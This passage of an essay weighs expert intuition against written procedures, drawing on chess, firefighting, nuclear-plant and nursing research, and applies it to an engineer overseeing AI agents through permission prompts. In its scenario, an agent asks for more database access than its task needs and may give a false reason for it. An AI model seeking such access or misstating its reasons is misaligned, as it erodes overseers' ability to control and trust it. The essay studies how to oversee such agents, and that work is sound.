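Chess allows a better test because players have official skill ratings and a computer can score every move. Klein reports that he and three colleagues found in a 1995 experiment that the first moves players thought of were much better than chance, and that Johnson and Raab later replicated the result. This supports the claim that experience produces plausible first options, but "better than chance" is a low standard for someone deciding whether to let an AI agent edit customer records.

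More recent evidence is less favorable to fast intuition. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared 20 grandmasters' slow games, which allowed an average of three minutes per move, with their fast games, which allowed about 7.5 seconds. A chess program calculated how much worse each move was than the best one available, measured in pawns. The average loss per move was 0.20 pawns in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, where 18 of the 20 players did worse.

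Vidulich and Tsang then looked at 11 world championship matches. The champions' quickest moves were generally better than their slower ones, probably because they moved quickly when the position was easy. But quick moves were much worse just before move 40, when players had to finish their allotted moves or run out of time. The champions could tell when a fast decision was safe, but this didn't help them when they were short of time and had to move fast anyway.

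An earlier experiment by Moxley and colleagues, which Vidulich and Tsang summarize, supports the same conclusion. Players said their thoughts aloud while looking for the best move. The stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones, and their final moves were better than their first ideas.

Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition is not the main basis of expertise. Klein's model can explain part of this result, because mental simulation takes time and a player with seven seconds can do less of it. But his stronger claim, that an expert's first option is usually good enough, seems to hold mainly for familiar or easy problems. Skill still matters at speed. Vidulich and Tsang cite a study of fast online games in which stronger players blundered less than weaker ones.

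None of these chess studies compared experts with people following a procedure. The trial of surgical-crisis checklists is more relevant to that comparison under time pressure, and it favored the checklists.

### Klein's argument about procedures

Klein's 2009 book *Streetlights and Shadows* challenges ten common beliefs, starting with the belief that teaching people procedures makes them more skillful. According to Farnam Street, Klein replaces this with the claim that in complex situations, people need judgment to follow procedures well and to go beyond them when necessary.

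His first premise is that applying a procedure takes judgment. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a sound rule, but it is useless to someone who can't tell that the roof is about to collapse, and no manual can describe how such a roof feels well enough to replace the experience of walking on many roofs. In the fireground study, a crew on a factory roof reported that it felt spongy. The commander went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, and then ordered everyone off.

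This premise is strong when the condition in a rule depends on trained perception, and weaker when a computer can check the condition. Software can detect that an agent has asked to change a database outside its assigned task. Deciding whether the agent's explanation is plausible depends more on trained perception, as judging the roof does.

Procedures also go out of date as equipment and working practices change. JoHo's *What does claim 1 entail?*, a student guide to the book, describes a study of four petrochemical refineries in the United States and Canada. Workers never completely trusted the procedural guides because they didn't know how current the guides were, and some procedures had become counterproductive. This is a serious problem for companies that replace their AI agents every few months. But an engineer's experience can go out of date for the same reason. Someone who learned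 how last year's agents fail may wrongly see the same pattern in a new agent that fails differently.

Klein's third premise is that procedures miss context. The people who write them cannot foresee every combination of events, and if they try, the manuals become so long that nobody can find the relevant page. In *Better Decisions*, a JPT article for petroleum engineers, Klein gives the example of a pump that sounded as if it were "pumping marbles". The control-room operator knew at once that gas was forming in the pump, most likely because the liquid level in the vessel feeding it was too low. Two electronic sensors and a manual gauge showed a normal level, but the operator raised the level and the noise stopped. A closed valve had cut off one sensor and the gauge, and the other sensor had failed.

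The operator was right to distrust the instruments, and a rule to act only on their readings would have prolonged the problem. But there was good evidence against the instruments. The noise had a well-known cause, and the two sensors disagreed even though both readings were in the normal range. The case is therefore similar to Meehl's broken leg example. It is also a single success chosen by an advocate of expertise, so Grove and Meehl's warning about remembering only the successful overrides applies.

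Finally, Klein argues that procedures can weaken the habit of thinking, and that people who only follow steps may become passive and stop trying to improve. According to JoHo, Klein draws on research in which procedures helped people with typical tasks, but people who understood the system did better in new situations. Klein went further when he told Bower (2010) that following standard procedures "interferes with tacit knowledge", which is what people know how to do but can't explain.

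In an interview with NASA's magazine for project managers, Klein told a story about a highly skilled control-room crew at a Canadian nuclear plant. Inspectors kept criticizing the crew for taking shortcuts, so the crew agreed to follow every procedure exactly at the next test. The procedures kept leading them back to the situation they had started from. The inspectors stopped the test and wrote the crew up for "malicious procedural compliance". Klein heard the story from another researcher. It shows that a procedure can be badly written, but it isn't evidence that procedures dull people's minds, since the crew had plainly kept their skills.

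### What Klein grants to procedures

In *Insight*, Klein calls procedures "extremely valuable" and says he would not want to fly with pilots who had forgotten their checklists. JoHo lists the uses Klein accepts in the book. Procedures help beginners get started, remind people of steps they might forget, and help them resume work after an interruption. They also reduce workload, let team members predict what their colleagues will do, preserve an organization's experience when staff turnover is high, and allow less experienced workers to do a reasonably acceptable job.

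These concessions cover most of the benefits that hospital checklists offer. Klein thinks procedures work best in well-ordered situations, where conditions are stable and context matters little. He disagrees with people who favor procedures mainly about how much important work is like that and whether a procedure can replace skill or only support it. Daniel Kahneman says in his introduction to *Insight* that Klein is "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition", though the two had by then agreed on conditions under which intuition deserves trust.

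### An overseer with seconds to act

If the model is right, an experienced overseer can make good use of 90 seconds. The model accounts for the decision of the veteran engineer in the night-shift example, who let the agent read the order records but not change them. The important cue was that the agent had asked for more access than it needed, and the typical action was to grant temporary read access. Before granting it, the engineer could imagine what the agent might do with it. The engineer would also expect an agent working on this fault to have opened files about delivery dates, and would have to reconsider if it had not.

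In the template that Gaube and colleagues filled in for air traffic control, controllers overseeing AI watch for recommendations that depart from typical pilot decisions or local conditions. They also consider how reliable the AI has been recently and how confident they are in their own judgment.

Most of the work in both cases is understanding the situation, so an overseer needs help with that. Klein and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that under time pressure, tools that list options would go unused or make decisions worse, while tools that help people understand the situation would improve decisions. For the engineer, the helpful tool would be a screen that shows the agent's last few actions and the exact records it would change, rather than a menu of five responses.

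The fireground figures may make fast decisions look easier than they are, because the officers' estimates left out the time they took to size up the situation before choosing an action. A commander can start sizing up a fire on the way there. An engineer who has been watching other agents may not know what this agent has been doing when the prompt arrives, and may spend most of the 90 seconds finding out.

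An AI agent supplies its own account of the situation, which could lead an experienced person to recognize the wrong pattern. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes a similar error, in which people have all the information they need but explain away each clue that conflicts with their first impression. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) describes an extension of Klein's model in which experts check and criticize their own intuitions when a situation is atypical or uncertain. This checking takes time, so an overseer who can pause the agent is much better able to do it than one who can only approve or refuse.

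### People without experience

The model explains what experienced people do, but a beginner has no typical action to start from and can't reliably imagine how one would turn out. When Klein looked at 25 poor decisions in a database, lack of experience was by far the most common cause. He recommends training with realistic scenarios, watching experts, and reviews that explain how a person misread the situation. These may eventually produce a good overseer, but someone has to oversee the AI in the meantime.

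In *Insight*, Klein worries that checklists for deciding whether to remove a child from home would crowd out a caseworker's sense that something is wrong in the family. But he also says that caseworkers are poorly paid and don't develop expertise, and that turnover is high. If so, it is unclear why anyone should trust a caseworker's sense over the checklist. Klein himself accepts that procedures are useful when turnover is high.

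The model also doesn't include a threshold for how many cases make a person experienced, or a way for people to tell by introspection whether they have reached it. A new engineer who has seen three similar faults may feel the same recognition as a colleague who has seen three hundred.

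## The case for deciding by task and by person

If a new engineer's sense of recognition feels the same as a veteran's, an employer needs some other way to decide which of them to trust. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who spent several years looking for one, argue that whether to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the task is and how much chance the person has had to learn it. They had expected to disagree about many things, because Kahneman had built his career on showing where intuition fails and Klein on showing where it works, but they ended up agreeing about most of them.

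### Valid cues and practice

Kahneman and Klein both treat intuition as recognition. If they are right, intuition is reliable only when the situation contains something worth recognizing and the person has had a chance to learn it.

An environment has high validity when observable cues are reliably related to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. Kahneman and Klein think medicine and firefighting meet this standard fairly well. A building about to collapse, for example, probably shows early signs of it. Stock picking doesn't meet the standard, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either. Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

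Experts can use cues they can't name. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. Judgments based on valid cues can still turn out badly. Poker counts as a high-validity environment because skilled players make better bets, even though they still lose many hands.

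People also need prolonged practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount varies enormously, from 10,000 hours for chess masters, by one estimate, to a few examples for a child learning to tell dogs from cats. Through practice, people learn only about the cases they have met. An experienced firefighter may never have had a chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding around its structure is damaged.

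The evidence for these conditions comes largely from comparing occupations. In a 1992 review, Shanteau listed fields in which experienced people perform well, including livestock judging, test flying, grain inspection and chess, and fields in which they perform poorly, including stockbroking, clinical psychology, court judging and intelligence analysis. Predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback helped to distinguish the first group from the second. Shanteau also found that experts do better when what they are judging stays the same, which suggests that an AI agent is harder to judge if it keeps working while the overseer reads its log.

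This reasoning becomes circular if people infer that a task was unpredictable because experts did badly at it, or that it had valid cues because they did well. Kahneman and Klein admit that validity can be hard to determine, and that nobody could be sure of Tetlock's result in advance. Even good conditions do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts, one of Kahneman and Klein's examples, had ample opportunity to learn but still put too much weight on a player's appearance. An employer can use the two conditions to rule out trusting someone's intuition, but needs to test the person's performance to justify trusting it.

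### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and timely, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. People in wicked environments can become very confident in wrong responses.

Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's best example, which he took from the writer Lewis Thomas. An early 20th-century physician often had a feeling that patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself. His predictions kept coming true, and this clear but misleading feedback gave him more and more reason to trust his intuition.

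An action can also hide what would have happened otherwise. A lender who turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Similarly, when an engineer refuses an agent's request, the log doesn't show whether the request was harmless or disastrous. After a year of refusals and no accidents, the engineer may feel like an excellent judge of agents without having learned whether any of the refusals prevented harm.

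### Expert at one part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

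It therefore makes more sense to judge the night-shift engineer's expertise task by task than in general. After years of repairing the shop's software, the engineer may know which faults cause wrong delivery dates but not how often an agent's stated reason for wanting more access is false. Both kinds of knowledge are relevant to the same permission prompt, and the engineer may feel equally sure of both.

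Confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is correct, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, though a quick check shows that it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

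Some professionals seem to know their limits. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their field, and suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error help people recognize their limits. On-call engineers may also know the limits of their skill at repairs, since they usually find out quickly when a repair has failed. But the same may not be true of their judgments about agents, where feedback can be much poorer.

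People in the same job also differ in how well they use their judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

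Grove and Meehl had no such evidence about deliberate overrides when they advised setting a high bar for them. Most overrides in this setting did not help, which supports that advice. But a complete ban would also have stopped the judges who improved on the algorithm. An employer would have to break down its override records by person to find similar overseers.

### When a formula should replace a person

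Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do significantly better than people in two very different situations:

- **Validity is very low.** The cues are so weak that people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. Loan approval is an example, because few borrowers default and no single fact about them predicts it well. Formulas are still often wrong at such tasks, but less often than people are.
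- **Validity is very high.** The right response is nearly always obvious, so a person can't improve on it and may miss it in a moment of inattention. Automatic trains at airports are an example.

Kahneman and Klein point out that the 136 studies pooled by Grove and colleagues mostly involved noisy or very complex situations. They found no clear case in which clinicians had missed a highly valid cue that a formula used. The studies therefore show that people do worse than formulas at poorly predictable tasks, not that people judge badly in general. This reading is fair, but it doesn't help an overseer whose own task may be poorly predictable.

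Between these extremes, there is room for expert judgment to do better. Kahneman and Klein do not say where the boundaries lie, and they agree that a formula needs demanding conditions of its own:

- confidence that it includes the right variables;
- a reliable, measurable outcome to predict;
- a body of similar past cases;
- enough benefit to justify the cost of building it;
- a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete.

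A formula for permission prompts might fail on several of these, because refused requests have no outcome to measure and the agents keep changing. An employer can write a script without this data, but then nobody knows how often the script is right.

### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein repeated his view that checklists suit repetitive tasks better than ambiguous ones. Kahneman disagreed and said that people need checklists most in low-validity situations, because a checklist may keep them from becoming overconfident.

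Klein and Kahneman seem to have had different kinds of checklist in mind. Klein meant lists of "if this, then that" rules. Kahneman wanted questions about how someone had reached a judgment, such as whether the information came from several sources or from one source repeated in different forms. Kahneman's kind of list could help the night-shift engineer even with an unfamiliar fault, because a question like "Have I looked at anything besides the agent's own explanation?" is useful whatever the fault is.

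Kahneman and Klein also disagree about rare problems. Kahneman trusts experts' intuitions only about things they have dealt with many times, while Klein would give more weight to their intuitions about rare problems. Kahneman advises people to put off forming an intuition until they have gathered the information. Klein worries that techniques for preventing errors can also prevent insights. When staff resist a formal method, Kahneman tends to see their resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to doubt the method. Both like the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists possible reasons.

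Kahneman and Klein each sound a little like the other on urgent decisions. Kahneman said that people under time pressure need to follow their intuition, while Klein said they should never act on a gut feeling without deliberately evaluating it. They were talking about business executives, who rarely have only 90 seconds to decide, but an overseer may have to choose between the two. Klein's advice is safer if there is time to follow it.

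### Rasmussen's three modes of behavior

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help an employer decide whom to trust with which tasks. They say less about what a person should do when a particular case arrives. Jens Rasmussen, who studied the operators of industrial plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, offered an account of this in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He distinguished three modes of behavior:

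- **Skill-based behavior** runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. People usually can't describe how they do it.
- **Rule-based behavior** applies a known rule to a familiar situation. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written instruction, and people can usually state it.
- **Knowledge-based behavior** is for unfamiliar situations where no known rule applies. People set an explicit goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or by reasoning about how the system works.

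An operator may need skill, rules or reasoning to use the same instrument. Suppose an operator is watching a meter that shows the flow through a pipe. Keeping the needle on a mark by adjusting the flow is skill-based. If the valve is closed but the meter still shows some flow, a rule tells the operator to recalibrate the meter. If the meter still shows flow after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to work out what else could cause the reading, such as a leak.

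In practice, people find it hard to stop looking for a rule. Rasmussen quotes testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. One operator had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure that covered only the kinds of accident the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew had been "still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although nobody had written one for what was happening.

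Rasmussen's modes only partly match the choice between procedures and expert judgment. A fire commander who recognizes a kitchen fire and sends in a crew with a hose is probably using a rule in Rasmussen's sense, though it may exist only in the commander's memory. That may be why Klein's team had trouble telling recognition from rule-following. In familiar situations, the choice is often between a written rule and one the expert has learned. In unfamiliar situations, neither rule fits, so the overseer has to work out a response or fall back on a general one, such as pausing the agent.

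Short deadlines also harm reasoning more than they harm the other two modes. Rasmussen notes that people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once and rarely go back to try another line of reasoning. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, propose that a screen should support all three modes without forcing people into a more demanding one than the task requires. The engineer should then be able to deal with a routine request at a glance and save some effort for requests that need careful reasoning.

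Reasoning is not always more accurate than intuition, even when people have plenty of time. Hogarth writes that intuition may be biased, but people who reason step by step may not know the right method or may misapply it. Mistakes in analysis also tend to be large. Hogarth imagines a supermarket clerk who misplaces a decimal point and announces a bill of $2,376.53. The customer knows roughly what a full cart costs and sees at once that the bill is wrong. In the same way, an engineer with a sense of how many records a repair normally changes could catch an error in a procedure.

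Hogarth predicts that intuition does better than reasoning when intuition's bias is small and the problem is hard to analyze, and worse when the bias is large and the problem is easy to analyze. Hogarth had not tested the whole framework, but cites an experiment by McMackin and Slovic that fits it. Having to give reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. The experiment did not involve written procedures, so it supports only the general idea of matching the method to the task.

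### A simple threshold model

How often would unfamiliar cases have to come up before an employer should prefer judgment to a procedure? Suppose an overseer must use one or the other for every case. Some share of cases, *p*, falls outside the procedure, and the rest are familiar. Let *a* be the procedure's advantage in accuracy on familiar cases, and *b* be judgment's advantage on the others. Judgment gains *b* on a share *p* of the cases and loses *a* on the remaining share, 1 − *p*. It is more accurate overall when

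*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The figures below are invented to show how the model works. They are not measurements of real overseers.

| | Correct on familiar cases | Correct on other cases | Judgment wins when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 95% | 20% | |
| Expert's judgment | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| Beginner's judgment | 70% | 30% | 71% |

For the expert, *a* is 5 points and *b* is 40, so the threshold is 5/45, or about 11%. For the beginner, *a* is 25 and *b* is 10, so the threshold is 25/35, or about 71%. If 20% of cases fall outside the procedure, the expert using judgment gets 84% of all cases right and the beginner using judgment gets 62%, while following the procedure gets 80%. An employer whose expert and beginner oversee the same agents should then let the expert use judgment and have the beginner follow the procedure.

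The thresholds depend heavily on the expert's accuracy. If the expert is right about only 85% of familiar cases and 40% of the others, the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. An employer that trusts experience without measuring accuracy could easily let experts use their judgment when a procedure would work better.

The model also weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an unfamiliar case does five times as much harm, *b* counts five times as much, and the thresholds fall to about 2% for the expert and 33% for the beginner. If the worst mistakes come from people reasoning their way out of following a sound rule on an ordinary night, the thresholds rise instead.

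### Telling the cases apart in time

Overseers can follow a procedure in some cases and use judgment in others. In this example, if 10% of cases fall outside the procedure, following the procedure alone gets 87.5% of cases right and using the expert's judgment alone gets 87%. An expert who could always tell the cases apart and used the better method for each would get 91.5%. This higher accuracy is the real attraction of deciding by task and by person, but it requires the overseer to recognize which kind of case has arrived before time runs out.

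The overseer doesn't have to be certain that a case falls outside the procedure. The same formula works for a single case if *p* is the chance that it does. With these figures, the expert should switch to judgment once that chance exceeds 11%, because switching unnecessarily does little harm and missing an unfamiliar case does a lot. The beginner should stay with the procedure unless the chance exceeds 71%. But most cases look unfamiliar to a beginner, so advice to "use your judgment if something seems unusual" could lead them to abandon the procedure when it is most useful.

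Experts may misjudge the chance too. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a situation is abnormal as a sign of real expertise, but they think people are poor at noticing that their own intuition has no sound basis. An expert might therefore spot an odd entry in the log but fail to realize that a familiar-looking request comes from a new version of the agent that behaves differently. The Three Mile Island operators were trained for their work and still kept looking for a procedure.

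An employer can avoid part of the problem by making some of these choices in advance. It can check whether a type of request has valid cues, who has had practice with it, and how their past decisions turned out, and then give different people different amounts of discretion. This helps whoever designs the job, but is much less useful to an engineer who has 90 seconds to handle a strange request. If the engineer can pause the agent safely, there may be time to find out what kind of case it is. Otherwise, someone has to decide beforehand what the engineer should do when in doubt.

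How well this approach works in practice depends on several questions that the model cannot answer:

- How much does experience improve people's decisions, and do rules that help beginners hold experts back? Nursing researchers have studied this for decades.
- When an event falls outside the procedure, do experienced people notice in time, and do they then do better than the procedure would have? Firefighters' accidents and escapes provide some of the evidence.
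- Can a drilled routine help a crew catch an automated system's mistakes within seconds, or does it make the crew more likely to go along with them? Military crews have faced this problem with automated weapons.
- Do people who oversee AI agents get the valid cues and accurate feedback that they need to build skill, or do they mostly get into the habit of approving requests?

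## Do procedures help beginners and hold back experts? Evidence from nursing

According to an influential theory in nursing, beginners need rules, but experts perform worse when they have to follow them. An employer who accepted this would give the night-shift script to an engineer in their first month and let a veteran ignore it. The theory was based on interviews. Since then, education researchers have run experiments on how guidance affects beginners and advanced learners, and hospitals have compared nurses' worries about patients with what then happened to those patients.

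### Five stages of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, developed the general form of the theory at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1980. They proposed that adults learn a skill in five stages, and often used driving as an example.

| Stage | How the person decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules that require no experience | Changes gear at a set speed |
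| Advanced beginner | Also uses features learned from real cases | Changes gear when the engine sounds strained |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and works out which features matter for it | Leaving a highway, considers the speed and road surface and decides whether to slow down |
| Proficient | Sees at once what is going on, then works out what to do | Senses that the car is going too fast for a wet curve, then decides whether to brake |
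| Expert | Sees what is going on and what to do together | Eases off the accelerator without thinking about it |

*Novice to Expert Nursing Theorist*, a chapter of an open nursing textbook, describes the model as situational, not based on talent. The same person can be an expert in one kind of situation and a novice in another.

Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied the stages to nurses in her 1984 book *From Novice to Expert*. In her account, students are novices and new graduates are usually advanced beginners. Nurses become competent after two or three years in the same kind of job, and proficient after about three to five. An experienced nurse who moves to an unfamiliar kind of ward may become a novice again.

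Benner thought students had to start with rules because they had no experience to draw on. But she thought rules also limited them, since students couldn't use a rule to decide which of several tasks mattered most at a given moment. She expected general rules to frustrate proficient nurses, who would reply with examples of patients for whom the rules were wrong. She claimed that experts perform worse if they have to pay attention to a formal rule.

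Benner objected only to imposing rules on experts in situations they know well. She accepted that experts need careful analysis when they meet a situation they have no experience of, or when their first understanding of a case turns out to be wrong.

### The interviews behind the theory

Benner's team interviewed nurses at six hospitals. They started with 21 pairs, each made up of a new graduate and the experienced nurse teaching them, and asked the two separately about patients they had both cared for. The team also interviewed or observed 51 other experienced nurses, 11 new graduates and 5 senior students. *From beginner to expert* (1992) drew on later group interviews with 105 intensive care nurses from eight hospitals and observations of some of them at work. It distinguished four levels of practice, starting with the advanced beginner.

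Two accounts of the same patient can show how differently a beginner and an expert see a case, but not that rules make experts worse, because the researchers did not have anyone do the same task with and without a rule. Benner's team also used the Dreyfus stages to interpret what the nurses told them, so the interviews are weak evidence that distinct stages exist. Skill might just as well grow gradually. Like the researchers who interviewed fire commanders, the team chose skilled people by experience and reputation, without checking what had happened to the nurses' patients.

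Critics have also attacked the theory's idea of expertise. In *Benner and expertise in nursing* (1995), Cash argued that Benner's work was a retreat into tradition and authority. This is a serious worry for anyone who manages overseers, because if experts can't explain their decisions and nobody may hold them to a rule, their colleagues have little except seniority to judge them by.

*Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* (Gobet and Chassy, 2008) discusses evidence for and against Benner's theory and proposes another, in which perception and conscious problem solving are closely connected. On this view, experts continue to reason deliberately as they improve, so there is less reason to expect a rule to disrupt them.

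### Guidance that slows advanced learners

Experiments in education provide better evidence that the same guidance can help one person and hinder another. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Slava Kalyuga, who has studied it for decades, explains it in terms of working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. Strong guidance keeps beginners from overloading it. Kalyuga writes in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that the same guidance may stop helping people who know more, or even hinder them. They already know what to do, so working through the guidance takes extra effort.

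In a 2001 experiment, Kalyuga and three colleagues taught trade apprentices to write programs for industrial control circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems themselves. After more training, they learned more from solving problems.

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of such research in 2025. They pooled 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. The effect sizes are differences between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores:

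- **Learners with little prior knowledge** did better with strong support, by 0.505. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support would outscore about 69% of beginners with weak support.
- **Learners with a lot of prior knowledge** did better with weak support, by 0.428. The average advanced learner with weak support would outscore about 67% of those with strong support.

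The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Learning & the Brain points out that no exact line separates low from high prior knowledge, so a teacher cannot use these averages as a rule for when to withdraw support.

These results only partly support Benner. Kalyuga notes that "expertise" in this research means knowledge of a narrow type of task, not a professional's high-level skill. An "expert" in one of these experiments could be a student who has finished a few lessons.

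The experiments also measured how much people learned from a lesson, while Benner's claim is about how well experts do their jobs. Guidance can have opposite effects on learning and performance. A veteran engineer who follows a script for a night may learn less about agents than one who works out each case, but still make fewer mistakes that night. The surgical teams in the crisis-checklist trial performed better with a list, but nobody tested whether they learned less. The expertise reversal effect is therefore a good reason to train experts differently from beginners, but not a reason to take procedures away from experts on a live shift.

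### How neonatal nurses' intuition became a course

The best-known example of nurses' intuition comes from a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter. They interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could recognize dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. They used the critical decision method, the interview technique Klein's team had developed with fire commanders.

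Klein describes a typical case in his 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*. A nurse new to the unit was caring for a premature baby whose temperature kept dropping slightly, so she turned up the heat in the incubator. She had also noticed a heel prick that was still bleeding, slightly off skin color and a slightly rounded belly, but none of these seemed alarming. The experienced nurse training her looked at the baby, saw the signs together and got a doctor to start antibiotics. A blood test later confirmed an infection. The new nurse had responded sensibly to one sign but did not know what the combination meant.

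The interviews produced about 70 cues, and more than a third of them were not in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein add that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on general training could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the project planned to record what the experts knew in a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have experienced and novice nurses judge how valid and useful it was. Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the cues with nurses from a different hospital and then created a course that taught new nurses to spot the early signs. The course spread widely in the profession.

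Other researchers have used the same approach. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) interviewed 14 neonatal nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts, and 5 less experienced nurses. The experts averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the others averaged two. More recently, Saravanan and colleagues combined critical decision interviews with a survey to reach consensus among experts. According to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they used the results to develop simulation training in recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

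Expert judgment and procedures are therefore less opposed than Benner's stages suggest. An expert's intuition can become a list of signs that a beginner can use without ten years of experience. The list doesn't capture all of the expertise, because a new nurse still has to recognize that a baby's color is off. But it gives the nurse a reason to look, and to call someone when several signs appear together.

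For the neonatal interviews, researchers collected incidents in which nurses had caught an infection, but did not count how often nurses felt the same alarm about a healthy baby. Most stories about intuition have the same weakness. Measuring false alarms requires recording nurses' worries before anyone knows how the patients will fare.

### Warning scores and nurses' worry

Hospitals also have a fixed procedure, called an early warning score, for noticing when patients are getting worse. A nurse measures vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, gives each one points according to how abnormal it is, and adds up the points. The total determines what the nurse must do. Under the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which Britain's Royal College of Physicians developed, a total of five or more requires an urgent review by a clinician.

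There was a good reason to introduce such scores, since even nurses who are skilled at recognizing patterns can't apply that skill to vital signs they haven't seen. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, a Danish fieldwork study, cites research on general wards from before NEWS was introduced in eastern Denmark in 2012. One in five patients developed abnormal vital signs, and these patients were three times as likely to die within 30 days. In half of these cases, the nurses did not know that the vital signs were abnormal.

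But a score based on vital signs misses problems that those signs don't show. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient having a heart attack who scores below five on NEWS but has other signs that need emergency care. It also notes that NEWS can produce many false alarms.

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw et al., 2015) reviewed research on what makes nurses worry about patients and found 37 signs, which it sorted into ten groups. Nurses often described being worried before the vital signs had changed. However, most of the studies looked back at patients already known to have deteriorated, which Douw and colleagues warned might have biased the results.

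The Dutch researchers then turned the signs into a worry score with nine indicators, including changes in breathing, agitation, pain and the patient's own feeling of being unwell. They tested the score by following surgical patients over time, and found that it improved on calling for help based on vital signs alone. As with the neonatal cues, nurses could now use a checklist for signs they had first recognized by intuition.

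In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift. They updated the rating if their worry changed. The researchers collected ratings for 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. For each one, three reviewers who had not cared for the patient examined the records without knowing the nurse's rating. In 380 cases, or 77%, at least two of the three agreed that the patient had been getting significantly worse and needed a doctor at the bedside.

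The ratings also predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours:

| Nurse's worry rating | Risk of transfer to intensive care per patient-day |
|---|---|
| All patients | 0.15% |
| 3 or 4 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 5.8% |

A patient with the highest rating was therefore about 38 times as likely as the average patient to go to intensive care the next day, but 94% of patients with that rating did not go. Such a high percentage is normal when the predicted event is rare. Many of these patients may also have been seriously ill and recovered on the ward because someone treated them.

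A common measure of accuracy is how often a score ranks a patient who will be transferred above one who won't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For the worry ratings, it was 0.92 when the researchers grouped them into three levels and 0.96 with all five. Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that nurses' worry is more accurate than most published early warning scores.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the published scores came from other studies and the researchers did not compare worry with a score on the same patients. The nurses could see their patients' vital signs, so some of their accuracy may have come from the same information that a score uses. Their worry could also cause the event it predicted. Nurses called a doctor or other clinician in 93% to 98% of the cases in which their worry rose to 2 or more, and that call could lead to a transfer.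 The study supports the researchers' recommendation to record worry alongside a score, but it does not support replacing the score with worry.

Experience made a modest difference. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations identified by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those identified by nurses with more. The only significant difference reported was at the one-year mark, which doesn't fit very well with a theory in which expertise takes five years or more. The result suggests that beginners improve quickly at this task, and that even their worries are usually right.

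### Letting nurses adjust the score

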